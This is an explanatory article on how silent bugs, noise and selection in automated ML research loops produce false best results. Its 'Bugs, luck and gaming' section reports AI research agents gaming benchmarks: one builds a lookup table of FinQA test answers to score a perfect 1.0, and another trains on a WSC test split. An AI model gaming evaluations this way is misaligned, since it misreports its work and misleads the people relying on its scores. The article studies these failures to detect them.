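# How automated research loops turn silent pipeline bugs into confident wrong conclusions, and the checks that catch them

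## Silent bugs, research loops and one case followed through

In automated machine-learning research, a program runs experiments on machine-learning models one after another and keeps whatever scores best. The simplest programs adjust a few settings, such as how fast a model learns, while more recent ones use a large language model to write the experiment code. In both cases, the score comes from ordinary code that can have bugs. A silent bug raises no error and lets the run finish but makes its result wrong. It does more harm than a bug that crashes the run, because the program uses the wrong score to choose later experiments and may end up presenting the bug's effect as a discovery.

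*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on AI agents that do this kind of research, describes one such case and includes the code. An agent was working on a task from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents enter competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. For each pair of chatbot answers, the agent's program had to give three probabilities: that people had judged model A the winner, model B the winner, or the pair a tie.

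The data held the outcome in three columns, with a 1 in the column for whatever had happened. The agent wanted one label per row, and a comment in its code gives those labels as 0, 1 and 2. But the command it chose, `idxmax`, returns the name of a column and not its position. The labels came out as text, while the call to the scoring function declared them to be integers. Slightly simplified:

```python
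cols = ["winner_model_a", "winner_model_b", "winner_tie"]
y = train[cols].idxmax(axis=1)               # text: "winner_model_b", ...
log_loss(y, predictions, labels=[0, 1, 2])   # 0.0, whatever the predictions
```

Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to what actually happened. For N examples and K possible outcomes it is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the model's probability for outcome k on example i, and yᵢₖ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A model that gives each of three outcomes one third scores ln 3, about 1.10, and confident mistakes cost far more. The function came from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library for Python. Its documentation page, scikit-learn's *log_loss*, adds that the function clips probabilities slightly short of 0 and 1, so even flawless predictions should come out a hair above zero.

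The agent's exact 0.0 came from the y terms, which the function fills in by matching each true label against the declared list. "winner_model_b" is not on the list 0, 1, 2, so every y in that row is 0, every product in the sum is 0, and the predictions have no effect on the result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues demonstrate this with arbitrary probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for three comparisons, none of them a tie. The loss calculated by hand is −ln 0.3, about 1.20, which is a little worse than guessing, but the function returned 0.0.

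The search then treated this candidate as its best, although the model behind it was unremarkable. When a search relies on such self-reported scores, no later candidate can beat zero, so the broken one stays ranked first until time runs out. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that its real test performance would be no better than chance, but they report no test score. Their claim does not obviously follow, since the bug they describe corrupts the measurement and may leave the model intact.

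The same code would crash today. According to the release notes, scikit-learn's *Version 1.7* (2025), `log_loss` has raised an error since June 2025 whenever the true labels include values missing from the declared list, so the agent must have been using an older release. Accuracy and several related measures had a similar gap for another year. They used to accept text labels set against numeric predictions in ordinary lists and many arrays, but now reject them, according to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026). By design, `log_loss` still assumes that the probability columns follow the alphabetical order of the labels, so a pipeline that orders them differently without declaring any labels gets a believable wrong number and no error.

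### The pipeline and the loop around it

A pipeline is all the code between raw data and a reported result. It loads the data, splits it, preprocesses it, trains a model, scores the model, and aggregates the scores, for example by averaging over several splits. The scorer is the code that computes the number the search uses to rank candidates. In the log-loss case, the mistake was made in preprocessing and took effect in the scorer, and each line was valid Python on its own.

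Silent bugs occur at other stages too. In September 2025, scikit-learn fixed one in a component that joins the output of several preprocessing steps. If a step returned data of the wrong shape, the component used to produce a meaningless combined table without raising an error, and the model that followed would train on it.

A research loop is a program that repeatedly proposes an experiment, runs it through a pipeline, scores it, and keeps the result to help choose the next one. Each pass is called a trial. In the AIRA2 system, a coordinating program randomly picks an earlier candidate from a stored population and gives it to a language-model agent to improve. It is more likely to pick higher-ranked candidates, and sometimes it picks two for the agent to combine. The agent writes and runs code until it has a new solution. The coordinating program then scores that solution and adds it to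 the population, where it can be picked in later trials.

The last step makes a wrong score more harmful in a loop than in a single experiment, where it misleads once. In a loop, the score also determines which code later trials start from, so if a candidate's scorer is broken, its descendants can inherit the bug.

Loops of this kind handle crashes well. When code raises an exception, an AIRA2 agent reads the error message, guesses at the cause and tries again within the same trial. A silent bug produces no error message. The loop therefore tends to repair or discard the bugs that raise errors, and those left in the surviving candidates are disproportionately silent. The change to `log_loss` matters more than it may seem to because it turned a silent mistake into one an agent can fix in a minute.

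Research loops differ in how much they can change. A hyperparameter optimizer varies only preset settings, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree, so if the pipeline has a bug, every trial runs the same buggy code. Scikit-learn's grid search, which tries every combination from a list of settings, had such a fault. Users can weight some examples more heavily than others, but before release 1.7 the search did not pass those weights to the scorer unless the user had switched on an optional feature. As a result, it could rank settings for a weighted problem by an unweighted score.

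A research agent is a language-model system that writes and runs experiment code and may also write up the results. It can introduce a new bug in any trial, so checking the pipeline before the search begins does not check the version the search selects. If the agent also writes the scorer, as in the log-loss case, it can introduce bugs in both the experiment and the code that scores it.

Both kinds of loop need held-out data, meaning data the model does not train on, for three purposes. Search data provides the scores that guide the loop from trial to trial. Selection data is used at the end to pick the final candidate. Test data is used to estimate how well that candidate will perform, and no decision in the loop may depend on it. Older usage has fewer names for these sets. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines validation data as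 the data for tuning a learning algorithm's settings and separates only test data from it. A "validation score" in the literature may therefore have guided the search, picked the winner, or done both. AIRA2 reserves a tenth of the labelled data for search and another tenth for selection, in addition to the competition's own test set.

The agent in the log-loss case used cross-validation, which divides the training data into several parts, trains on all but one, scores on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. This guards against lucky scores, but neither it nor a separate selection set could have helped here, because the scorer returned 0.0 for any predictions on any data.

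### Bugs, luck and gaming

A score can be too good for several reasons, which papers on research agents often discuss together. Hambardzumyan and colleagues treat them all as contributing to a "generalization gap", the difference between the score that guides the search and the score on test data. The reasons need separate names because their remedies differ.

The log-loss case is an unintended bug: the number is wrong because the code does something its author did not mean it to do.

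A search can overfit to noise even when the code has no errors. If each score is a correct but noisy measurement, a search that compares many scores and keeps the highest will tend to keep a lucky one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran agents that drew their own validation splits and reported their own scores, and saw performance peak early and then decline. They blame "lucky" splits, in which a mediocre solution happened to face easy examples, outscored better ones, and became the base for further search. They reserve the word "overfitting" for a search that memorises its evaluation data, which they argue was not the cause, but selecting solutions for their lucky scores is also overfitting in the wider sense of fitting to noise.

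Rerunning the experiment helps distinguish a lucky score from a scoring bug. A lucky score drops when the candidate is tested on fresh examples, while the log-loss bug would produce a perfect score every time. Separating the two after the fact is harder. The AIRA2 paper reports seeing both, but the change that ended the decline in its experiments held the data splits constant and took scoring away from the agents at the same time, so the improvement cannot show how much of the trouble came from luck and how much from broken scoring code.

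The third possibility is gaming, and the same paper has an example. On FinQA, a benchmark of questions about company finances, the agent downloaded the benchmark's public repository, took the correct answers from the development and test files, and built a table matching each test question to its answer. It used a language model only for questions that the table missed. The agent scored a perfect 1.0, against a best published score of 0.78, even though the scorer worked correctly and luck played no part.

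The code alone is enough to judge the lookup table deliberate, because a table that maps test questions to test answers has no use except to raise the score. In the log-loss case the code suggests a mistake, since the comment giving the labels as 0, 1 and 2 is what a programmer who had misremembered `idxmax` would write. Both appear in the results as perfect scores, and it took a manual audit of the solution code to find the lookup table.

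Some cases are hard to classify as deliberate or accidental. In all three of its record-beating runs on WSC, a test of pronoun resolution, the agent downloaded the public validation split and added it to its training data. Using extra public data is common in competitions, but the suite that set this task uses that same split as its test set. The result was data leakage, meaning that the model received information it would not have in real use. Hambardzumyan and colleagues count this among the shortcuts. The download alone does not show whether the agent exploited the overlap or stumbled into it, but the score is worthless either way.

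### Testing without a known answer

The usual way to find a bug is to run the program on an input whose correct output is known and compare the results. Software testers call the source of the correct output an oracle, and machine learning mostly lacks one. Zhang and colleagues explain the difficulty with an old remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would write such programs if the correct answers were already available. Some authors even call machine-learning systems "non-testable".

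That label needs some care in a research setting. Held-out data comes with correct answers, which are enough to check whether a single prediction is right. But no file contains the score that a correct implementation of a new idea should get, and the loop runs the trial to find that score. If the result is 0.81, it can be compared only with the scores of earlier trials, which came from similar code.

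A wrong score is also hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues note that low accuracy typically results from the training data, the program and the underlying library together, and that an error can grow or fade as it passes from one to the next. They therefore define a machine-learning bug broadly, as any imperfection in the data, program or library that makes the system behave differently than required. Silent bugs are those that cause such a difference without any obvious sign.

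Learning algorithms make silent bugs harder to notice because training can still fit a model to the data despite many faults. Until June 2026, for example, scikit-learn's implementation of gradient boosting, a popular method that builds a model from many small decision trees, scaled an internal quantity incorrectly under the default settings. In some cases, the resulting trees differed from the ones the method should have built, but they were still fitted to the data and still made predictions.

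scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the notes for a release still in development in November 2026, describe an even quieter fault. It affected a calibration routine, whose purpose is to adjust a classifier's probabilities so that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. If the classes carried labels such as −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1, the routine fitted the wrong adjustment "without any error or warning". The predicted classes did not change. Anyone who checked the model by its accuracy would have found nothing amiss, and only a measure that looks at the probabilities themselves, such as log loss, could have moved.

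A research loop can easily attribute the effect of a fault like that to the idea it is testing. If the fault lowers accuracy by two points, the idea looks mediocre and the search moves on, while a two-point gain makes the idea look good. Either conclusion is reasonable given the loop's evidence, because most ideas are mediocre and a few are good.

By that standard, the log-loss bug was an easy one. Nobody knew the correct score for the agent's model, but the correct score for some simpler inputs was known. Predicting one third for every outcome must give a log loss of 1.10, whatever the data, but the agent's scorer would have returned 0.0.

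## What studies of machine-learning bugs have found

Researchers collect hundreds of bug reports and sort them by symptom and cause to learn how common different kinds of bugs are and where to look for more. A release note about a single bug shows only that the bug existed. Most of the reports come from GitHub, where developers of open-source libraries keep their code and a public list of problems, called issues. Others come from question sites such as Stack Overflow.

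The first studies of machine-learning bugs grouped crashes and silent faults together. In 2018 Yuhao Zhang and others catalogued faults in programs built on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Islam and others covered several libraries in 2019, and Humbatova and others published a taxonomy in 2020 that researchers still use to label faults. All three studies predate the compilers and multi-GPU training frameworks used for today's large models, so they are now useful mainly for their categories of faults.

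### How common silent bugs are, and what they do

Crashes are still the most common symptom in recent collections of bugs, but silent bugs are also common. In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from 6,204 code changes made in 2024 to Transformers and vLLM, two libraries for large language models, and kept 313 that fixed a real bug. In Transformers, 57 per cent of the bugs caused a crash and 37 per cent let the program finish with a wrong result. In vLLM, the shares were 47 and 43 per cent.

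Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, studied only silent bugs. They started with 1,168 closed issues labeled as bugs in Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most users program with. Three of the researchers independently read every issue and voted on whether it described a real, reproducible, silent bug that the developers had since fixed. All three rejected 1,032 issues. After discussing the disputed issues and removing duplicates, the team had 77 bugs, which it sorted into seven scenarios by their effect on a user's program.

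| Scenario | Share of the 77 bugs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | Average loss is wrong when the last batch is smaller |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | Model keeps training after the user sets the learning rate to zero |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | Progress bar floods the screen |
| Wrong save or reload | 13% | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after saving and reloading |
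| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | A custom layer reports the wrong output shape |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Repeated evaluation eats memory and runs 25 times slower |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3.9% | A model contains duplicate layers |

They also graded each bug from 1 to 4 by how deep its effects went. Level 1 bugs affect the user interface, and level 2 bugs affect the information a user gets about the model. Level 3 bugs affect the model's inner workings but barely change its outputs, while level 4 bugs affect its results. Of the level 4 bugs, 13 were wrong calculations and another 6 were faulty saving or reloading. In a survey of 103 developers, most agreed with the categories and the scale. The display and performance bugs, about a quarter of the collection, would mostly not change an experiment's result.

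The grades suit a person building one model, but a research loop would need different ones. The averaging bug in the table's first row shows why. If three examples have losses of 10, 10 and 9, the true mean is 9.67. Keras reported that value with batches of one or three. With batches of two, it averaged the two batch means, 10 and 9, without accounting for the second batch being half the size, and reported 9.5. Tambon and colleagues put this bug at level 2 because it didn't harm the model. But a hyperparameter optimizer ranks trials by the reported loss, so one comparing batch sizes would have ranked two highest because of the bug. The error shrinks as the number of batches grows, but it still varies with batch size, which optimizers often tune.

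### Where the causes lie

In the broadest attempt to locate the causes, *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 88 silent errors in neural network training. Seventy were GitHub issues, 16 were forum posts and 2 came from industrial reports. The team searched for words such as "silent" and "correctness", then kept well-documented cases with a known cause and a serious effect. They traced 32 per cent of the errors to the user's code, 32 per cent to the framework (the library that runs the training), 12 per cent to mathematical operations, 12 per cent to hardware and its drivers, 8 per cent to compilers and 4 per cent to other causes.

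The mistakes in user code are often a single missing or misplaced line. One user forgot the command that clears old gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust each weight, so every update also included gradients from earlier steps. Another created the optimizer before transforming the model, so the optimizer updated the wrong parameters. The category also includes poor design choices, such as an unsuitable loss function, so bugs in the strict sense make up less than 32 per cent.

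However, the way the team collected its cases probably understates the share of silent errors that start in users' own code. People use a library's issue list to report problems with the library, while a researcher who finds a mistake in a private script usually fixes it and tells nobody. The share is likely even higher for research agents, which write new code in every trial. The figures are stronger evidence that many silent errors start in the software beneath the user's code than that two thirds of them do.

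Frameworks that spread training over many GPUs add bugs of their own. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined 308 resolved bugs: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong results and failed builds. In one silent case, Colossal-AI's data loader repeatedly fed the model the same prompts. In another, DeepSpeed ran two operations in the wrong order. The optimizer then used its default learning rate instead of the one the user had scheduled, so an experiment on learning rates would not have tested the intended ones.

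Such bugs are hard to trace because almost every type of cause in the collection could produce any of the main symptoms. Yet 48 per cent of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer. API misuse, calling an existing function in a way that does not fit how it works, was among the leading causes in the collection. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that it was the leading cause in their study, accounting for 32 per cent of the bugs in Transformers and 48 per cent in vLLM. The `idxmax` mistake in the log-loss case was also API misuse, but an agent made it in its own script.

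Compilers account for a smaller share, but their bugs are especially hard to catch by reading the source code. PyTorch, the library behind most current language models, has a compiler called `torch.compile` that rewrites a model into a faster program that should compute the same thing. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, or 19 per cent, a compiled model gave wrong outputs without any error. Compiler crashes were about as common. One such silent bug stopped the language model OLMo from converging in training.

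Li and colleagues filtered 2,542 issues down to 116 confirmed bugs with a known cause and examined those more closely. The largest group, 25 bugs, involved operations that overwrite data in memory. Typically, the compiler did not record that two variables shared the same memory, so a change to one did not appear in the other.

In a simpler example, a model adds one to an internal counter on each call and returns the next entry from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had stored an earlier version of the computation and reused it after the counter had changed. A test that called the model four times or fewer would have passed. Li and colleagues also tried five existing fuzzers, tools that generate test programs automatically, which together caught 33.8 per cent of the bugs in their benchmark. Most fuzzers compile a model once, so they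 never trigger faults that need repeated calls.

### The BLOOM-176B case

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters, developed in a project led by the AI company Hugging Face. Training took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs, from March to July 2022, according to the company's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The project's software included an optimizer that the company says a developer wrote "in the last moment".

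A model this large does not fit on one GPU. Tensor parallelism splits each large layer across a group of GPUs, with one piece on each. Every GPU in the group also keeps a full copy of the layers that are too small to be worth splitting. These include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network and holds under 1 per cent of the weights. The copies start out identical and stay identical as long as each GPU applies the same update.

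The bug was in gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update. If the gradient's length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c, the optimizer multiplies g by c/‖g‖ before using it. The optimizer should count a copied layer only once when it computes ‖g‖, skipping the duplicates, but it must scale every copy. Conference slides by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues show that the instruction to skip duplicates was mistakenly placed in the scaling step.

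So whenever clipping took effect, the first GPU in a group applied the clipped gradient to its copy of the model and the others applied the full one. With plain gradient descent, one such step moves two identical copies apart by η(1 − c/‖g‖)g, where η is the learning rate, g is the full gradient and c is the clipping threshold. The copies still differed at the next clipped step because nothing in the training resynchronized them.

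The loss looked normal throughout. A likely reason is that each GPU kept using its own copy, and the rest of the network could adapt to the differences. The differences become a problem when somebody merges the pieces into a single file, to release the model or to continue training on a different number of GPUs, because the file has room for only one copy. BLOOM's developers found the divergence after 10 days, while investigating another error, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues call lucky. They give inconsistent figures for how long the subsequent work took. They report 9 further days for merging the weights and limiting the damage in one passage, 12 days for diagnosis and repair in another, and 4 days in the slides. Hugging Face's article does not mention the bug and describes the training as "surprisingly smooth", which is accurate for the loss curve.

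To measure the harm, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, with its layers split four ways. Merging the diverged copies raised the test loss by 2.74 per cent after 2,000 iterations and 4.67 per cent after 4,000. The increase in validation loss was smaller, at 1.14 and 3.05 per cent. These were short runs of a small model, so we can't infer from them how much the bug would have harmed BLOOM.

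The damage also depends on how often clipping takes effect, so in a search over learning rates or clipping limits, this bug would harm some trials more than others. The difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of the learning rate or clipping limit itself.

### Faulty hardware

Chips sometimes compute a wrong result without signaling an error, even when the code is correct. This is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports of it in very large runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

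Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of such faults. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at the same time. They fixed the order of all operations so that two healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers, which meant that any difference had to come from the hardware.

The error at a single step was small, at most about 5 per cent of the gradient's length. Over a longer stretch of pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the loss stayed close to that of the healthy machine, but the weights drifted towards a different solution. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, mostly worked about as well as on healthy machines. But on some faulty machines the loss spiked, and a few of those runs ended with ruined weights.

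Experiments with simulated faults have had similar results. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied intermittent corruption in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found both brief spikes in the loss and lasting drift in the weights. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which studied permanent GPU faults, reports that the loss looked normal in many runs, while a few extreme runs diverged.

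The best field evidence comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Testing before deployment caught a quarter of the faults, while 40 per cent appeared about a year into service. Memory error counts and temperatures looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular operations and input values.

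Engineers at ByteDance usually suspected the software first and could spend weeks looking for a bug. In one case they started ten runs from the same saved model. Six spiked, at different steps, and the other four did not spike. A coding error would normally appear at the same step in every run. Repeating a suspect run on fewer GPUs did not reveal the cause, because using fewer GPUs changed the loss more than the faulty GPU did.

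A research loop running on a few GPUs will rarely encounter a fault like this. If it does, the faulty device can corrupt one trial after another, making the settings tested on it look worse, or occasionally better, than they are.

### What loss curves and code review miss

People who train models mostly watch the loss, but the evidence above suggests that it reveals severe faults and often doesn't reveal mild ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this by altering a tenth of the values inside a model during training, by 1 per cent in one run and 10 per cent in another. The loss initially changed by less than 5 per cent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. A separate comparison on faulty GPUs found wrong values inside the model well before the loss changed.

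Ordinary software bugs can go unnoticed in the same way. In one of the 88 cases that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected, a user's script resized images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224, which gave each image about 21 times as many pixels. Loss and accuracy changed as they do in any run, and the main sign of trouble was slow training.

Loss curves, like final scores, are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct one looks like. It is better to check something whose correct value is known. In BLOOM, the copies of a layer on different GPUs should have been equal, and a direct comparison would have failed soon after the first clipped step. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built their detection tool, TrainCheck, around such properties.

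Code review misses a different set of bugs, those outside the code being reviewed. A careful reader could have spotted the text labels in the log-loss case because the mistake was in the agent's own script. But reading a training script would not reveal a misplaced instruction inside DeepSpeed, a stale computation in the compiler or a worn-out GPU. To find those, a test has to run the real pipeline in a similar set-up, with the installed library versions and on the machines that will do the work. BLOOM's bug could not have occurred on a single GPU, because there would have been only one copy of each layer. Hugging Face likewise mentions several problems that appeared only once training ran on all 48 of its machines.

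Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran the test suites of Transformers and vLLM against the bugs they had collected, and the tests missed most of them. This is partly a result of the method, since a bug that the tests caught would seldom have reached the published code. Of the bugs that escaped, 42 per cent did so because the tests lacked a suitable test case and 32 per cent because no test exercised the relevant code. In the remaining 26 per cent, the test ran, but its oracle, the check on its output, was too loose to detect the error.

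### Bugs that nobody noticed

All these collections are biased toward bugs that somebody noticed and reported, and usually that a developer also confirmed and fixed. Li and colleagues dropped 93 issues that PyTorch's developers had not confirmed, and Tambon and colleagues accepted only bugs with a fix. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues chose cases partly for their impact, so their conclusion that silent errors have severe consequences follows in part from the selection. The studies can measure what share of known bugs came from the compiler. They don't count the experiments that went right, so they can't be used to estimate what share of experiments a silent bug has spoiled.

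Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, had a language model study old bug reports and write tests for similar functions elsewhere in the same library. The tests found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch that nobody had reported, and 74 per cent of them had been there for more than three years. A common automatic check, which runs the same operation on a CPU and a GPU and compares the answers, would have missed 96 per cent of them. Because the search began from past reports, the sample leans towards familiar kinds of bug, and stranger ones may well have lasted longer.

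The benchmarks that researchers use to test bug-finding tools also have problems. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined 490 supposedly real faults from five benchmarks, 305 of which were suitable for their analysis. They checked whether the faulty code and the fix each matched the original report, whether the training data was the same, and whether that data was realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4 per cent) met all four conditions. The team then tried to reproduce 90 faults, after relaxing the data conditions for array-shape errors, and succeeded with 49.

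The five benchmarks cover faults in users' programs and do not include the collections of Tambon, Li or the TrainCheck team, so the result does not affect those distributions. It does weaken claims about tools tested on the benchmarks, because if a tool finds most of the faults in one, many of them may be versions of a bug that no programmer ever faced.

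## How a search turns a bug into its best result

A search compares trials only with one another, so the damage a bug does depends on how it changes the differences between their scores. A bug that adds half a point to a single trial's score can change which trial wins, even though adding five points to every score may not.

### Three effects on the scores

Write the score of a trial with settings λ as

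score(λ) = f(λ) + b(λ) + ε

where f is the true performance, b is the error that the bug adds, and ε is random noise, for example from the order in which the model sees its training data. If b is the same for every trial, the ranking survives and only the reported level is wrong. If b is larger for some settings than for others, the ranking can be wrong too. And if the bug cancels the influence of a setting altogether, f + b stays constant as that setting varies, and noise alone picks the winning value.

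Suppose an optimizer tries three learning rates and scores each model on 1,000 examples. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, for a correct pipeline and three broken ones.

| Learning rate | Correct pipeline | Scorer divides by 940 instead of 1,000 | Bug adds 3 points at the highest rate | Every trial really trains at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| 0.01 | 82.0 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 79.7 |
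| 0.1 | 81.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 80.5 |

With the wrong divisor, all three scores rise by about five points and the optimizer still picks 0.01. The error matters only when somebody compares 87.2 with a figure from another pipeline. The three-point bonus makes the optimizer pick 0.1 and report 84 for a model whose true score is 81. The Keras averaging bug, which gave some batch sizes a better loss than others, would have had a similar effect. In the last column the optimizer also picks 0.1, but its lead is 0.3 points, which another run could easily reverse. The DeepSpeed bug that replaced the scheduled learning rate with a default would have produced a column like this.

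People usually follow a search on a convergence plot, which shows the best score so far against the number of trials, so the line can never get worse. A bug that shifts every score equally produces a normal curve at the wrong height, and nobody will notice unless the height is implausible. A bug that favours some settings often produces a sudden improvement when a trial first reaches them, followed by a plateau, but so does a real discovery. If the bug's effect grows gradually along the range of a setting, an optimizer that learns from earlier scores will follow it, and the plot will improve steadily, as it would in a successful search.

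The plot also climbs when the score ignores the settings, because the highest of a set of noisy scores tends to rise as more are added. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected size of this effect for normally distributed noise. The best of 4 scores is 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it. After 100 trials the figure is about 2.5. The curve therefore rises quickly and then flattens, as it would in a search that was finding better settings. The plot reveals the fault only if the trials have no noise, in which case it is flat from the first trial. A plot of every trial's score against the setting is more informative, because the points show no pattern when the setting has no effect.

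Some real search records show signs that scores stopped responding to the settings. *We Won't Get Fooled Again* (Traoré, Camero and Zhu, 2023) examined 119 classification problems from two collections, one for tuning image-recognition networks and one for tuning XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. In most of the problems, large groups of very different settings shared the same poor score.

In *HPO*, an earlier workshop paper, Traoré, Camero and Zhu (2022) studied ten of the image problems. For each problem they drew 1,000 random combinations of 15 settings and plotted each combination's accuracy against its distance from the best known one. They reasoned that a fault in the pipeline would affect combinations near and far alike, and so leave horizontal bands on the plot. They found bands on four datasets, at about 50, 25, 65 and 20 per cent accuracy respectively. These levels appeared to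 match the share of the most common class, which is the accuracy of a model that gives every image that label. Where the bands were strong, a combination's score was also a worse guide to its neighbours' scores, which makes it harder for an optimizer to improve by small steps.

It is less clear whether a fault caused the bands. Traoré and colleagues acknowledge that the learning algorithm may just behave this way with bad settings. This is a serious objection, because a learning rate that is far too high can ruin a network even in a correct pipeline. The bands show that many trials went to useless models, but not that there was a bug. A band that covers settings known to work well would be good reason to look for one.

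### How selection multiplies a rare bug

A research agent writes new code in every trial, so every trial brings another chance of a bug. Let p be the probability that a trial contains a bug whose score beats every honest one. A single trial avoids it with probability 1 − p, and N independent trials all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. A search that keeps the highest score therefore ends with a buggy winner with probability

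P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 per cent, this comes to 18 per cent for 20 trials, 63 per cent for 100 and 99.3 per cent for 500, although the quality of the code is the same in all three searches. Even a bug that occurs once in a thousand trials produces the top result in 39 per cent of searches with 500 trials.

The formula assumes an unbeatable false score, like the log loss of exactly zero. Most bugs give a smaller advantage, but even that can be enough to win the search. Suppose the honest scores in a 500-trial search follow a normal distribution and a bug improves the scores of 1 per cent of trials. If the improvement is one standard deviation, a buggy trial wins about 12 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations it wins slightly more than half the time, and at three nearly nine times in ten. The search selects against bugs that worsen the score, so its best result can come from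 a bug that improves the score even if most bugs worsen it.

For a hyperparameter optimizer, which runs the same code every time, p is the share of settings that trigger the bug. The formula then holds for random search, which draws each trial independently. An optimizer that uses earlier scores to choose later settings will do worse than random search once it triggers the bug, because it will concentrate its remaining trials near the settings that triggered it.

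Real improvements also become rarer as a search goes on, which leaves fewer of them to outscore a false gain of a few points. Hu and Tang studied small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task, in loops that kept a rewrite only if it scored better. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites, depending on the set-up, were real improvements when Hu and Tang scored them on 600 separate examples.

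Loops that build on earlier candidates add a second kind of amplification. In the AIRA2 system, Hambardzumyan and colleagues rank the N candidates in the population from best (rank 1) to worst (rank N) and choose the one with rank r as a parent with probability

p(r) = (N − r + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − j + 1)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all ranks j. The parameter T controls how strongly the rule favours the leaders. They set it to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. With ten candidates, the weights are 10⁵ for the first, 9⁵ for the second and so on down to 1, adding up to 220,825. The top candidate is chosen 100,000 / 220,825 of the time, or 45 per cent, while the second gets 27 per cent and the third 15 per cent.

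In a population of 100, the top candidate's share falls to about 6 per cent, but the top ten together still get 47 per cent. If agents score themselves, a candidate with a faulty scorer and its descendants could soon fill the top ten. AIRA2 also combines two parents in 15 per cent of cases. In a self-scoring loop, this could carry the faulty code into a lineage that had been free of it. AIRA2 prevents this by scoring candidates externally, but a bug in the training or preprocessing code can still pass from parent to child.

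Hambardzumyan and colleagues use ranks because scores come in very different units from task to task. As a side effect, the size of a false gain no longer affects selection. A candidate that leads by a thousandth of a point gets the same number of descendants as one with an implausibly perfect score, and it is much less likely to be noticed.

### Picking the wrong winner without a bug

A search can also settle on the wrong trial when all the code is correct. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens. They call the setting with the best validation score so far the incumbent. Overtuning at step t is the amount by which the current incumbent's test error exceeds the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point:

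overtuning(t) = test(λ*ₜ) − min over s ≤ t of test(λ*ₛ)

Here λ*ₜ is the incumbent at step t and test(λ) is the test error of setting λ. To compare different tasks, they divide this by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent achieved over the first setting, which gives the relative overtuning. If the test error starts at 0.20, falls to 0.15 and ends at 0.17, the search has lost 0.02 of a 0.05 gain, so its relative overtuning is 0.4. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first setting tried.

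Schneider and colleagues distinguish overtuning from the ordinary difference between validation and test error. Overtuning requires such a difference, but the difference alone need not change which setting the search picks. Similarly, a bug that shifts every score equally can make the reported score badly wrong while the search still picks the right setting.

They calculated relative overtuning for the published records of seven large tuning studies. They left out the roughly 38.5 per cent of searches that had improved test performance by less than 0.001, because such small gains make the ratio unstable. Among the rest, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning, and 70 per cent had lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. About 10 per cent had lost everything they gained and ended below their starting point, though the share among all searches, including those left out, may be different.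 One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the searches were affected, and over 15 per cent severely.

More thorough validation and more data both reduce overtuning, as one would expect for noise. In 14,400 random searches on small datasets, Schneider and colleagues found that five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds of overtuning by about 38 per cent compared with a single held-out split. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds by about 47 per cent. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

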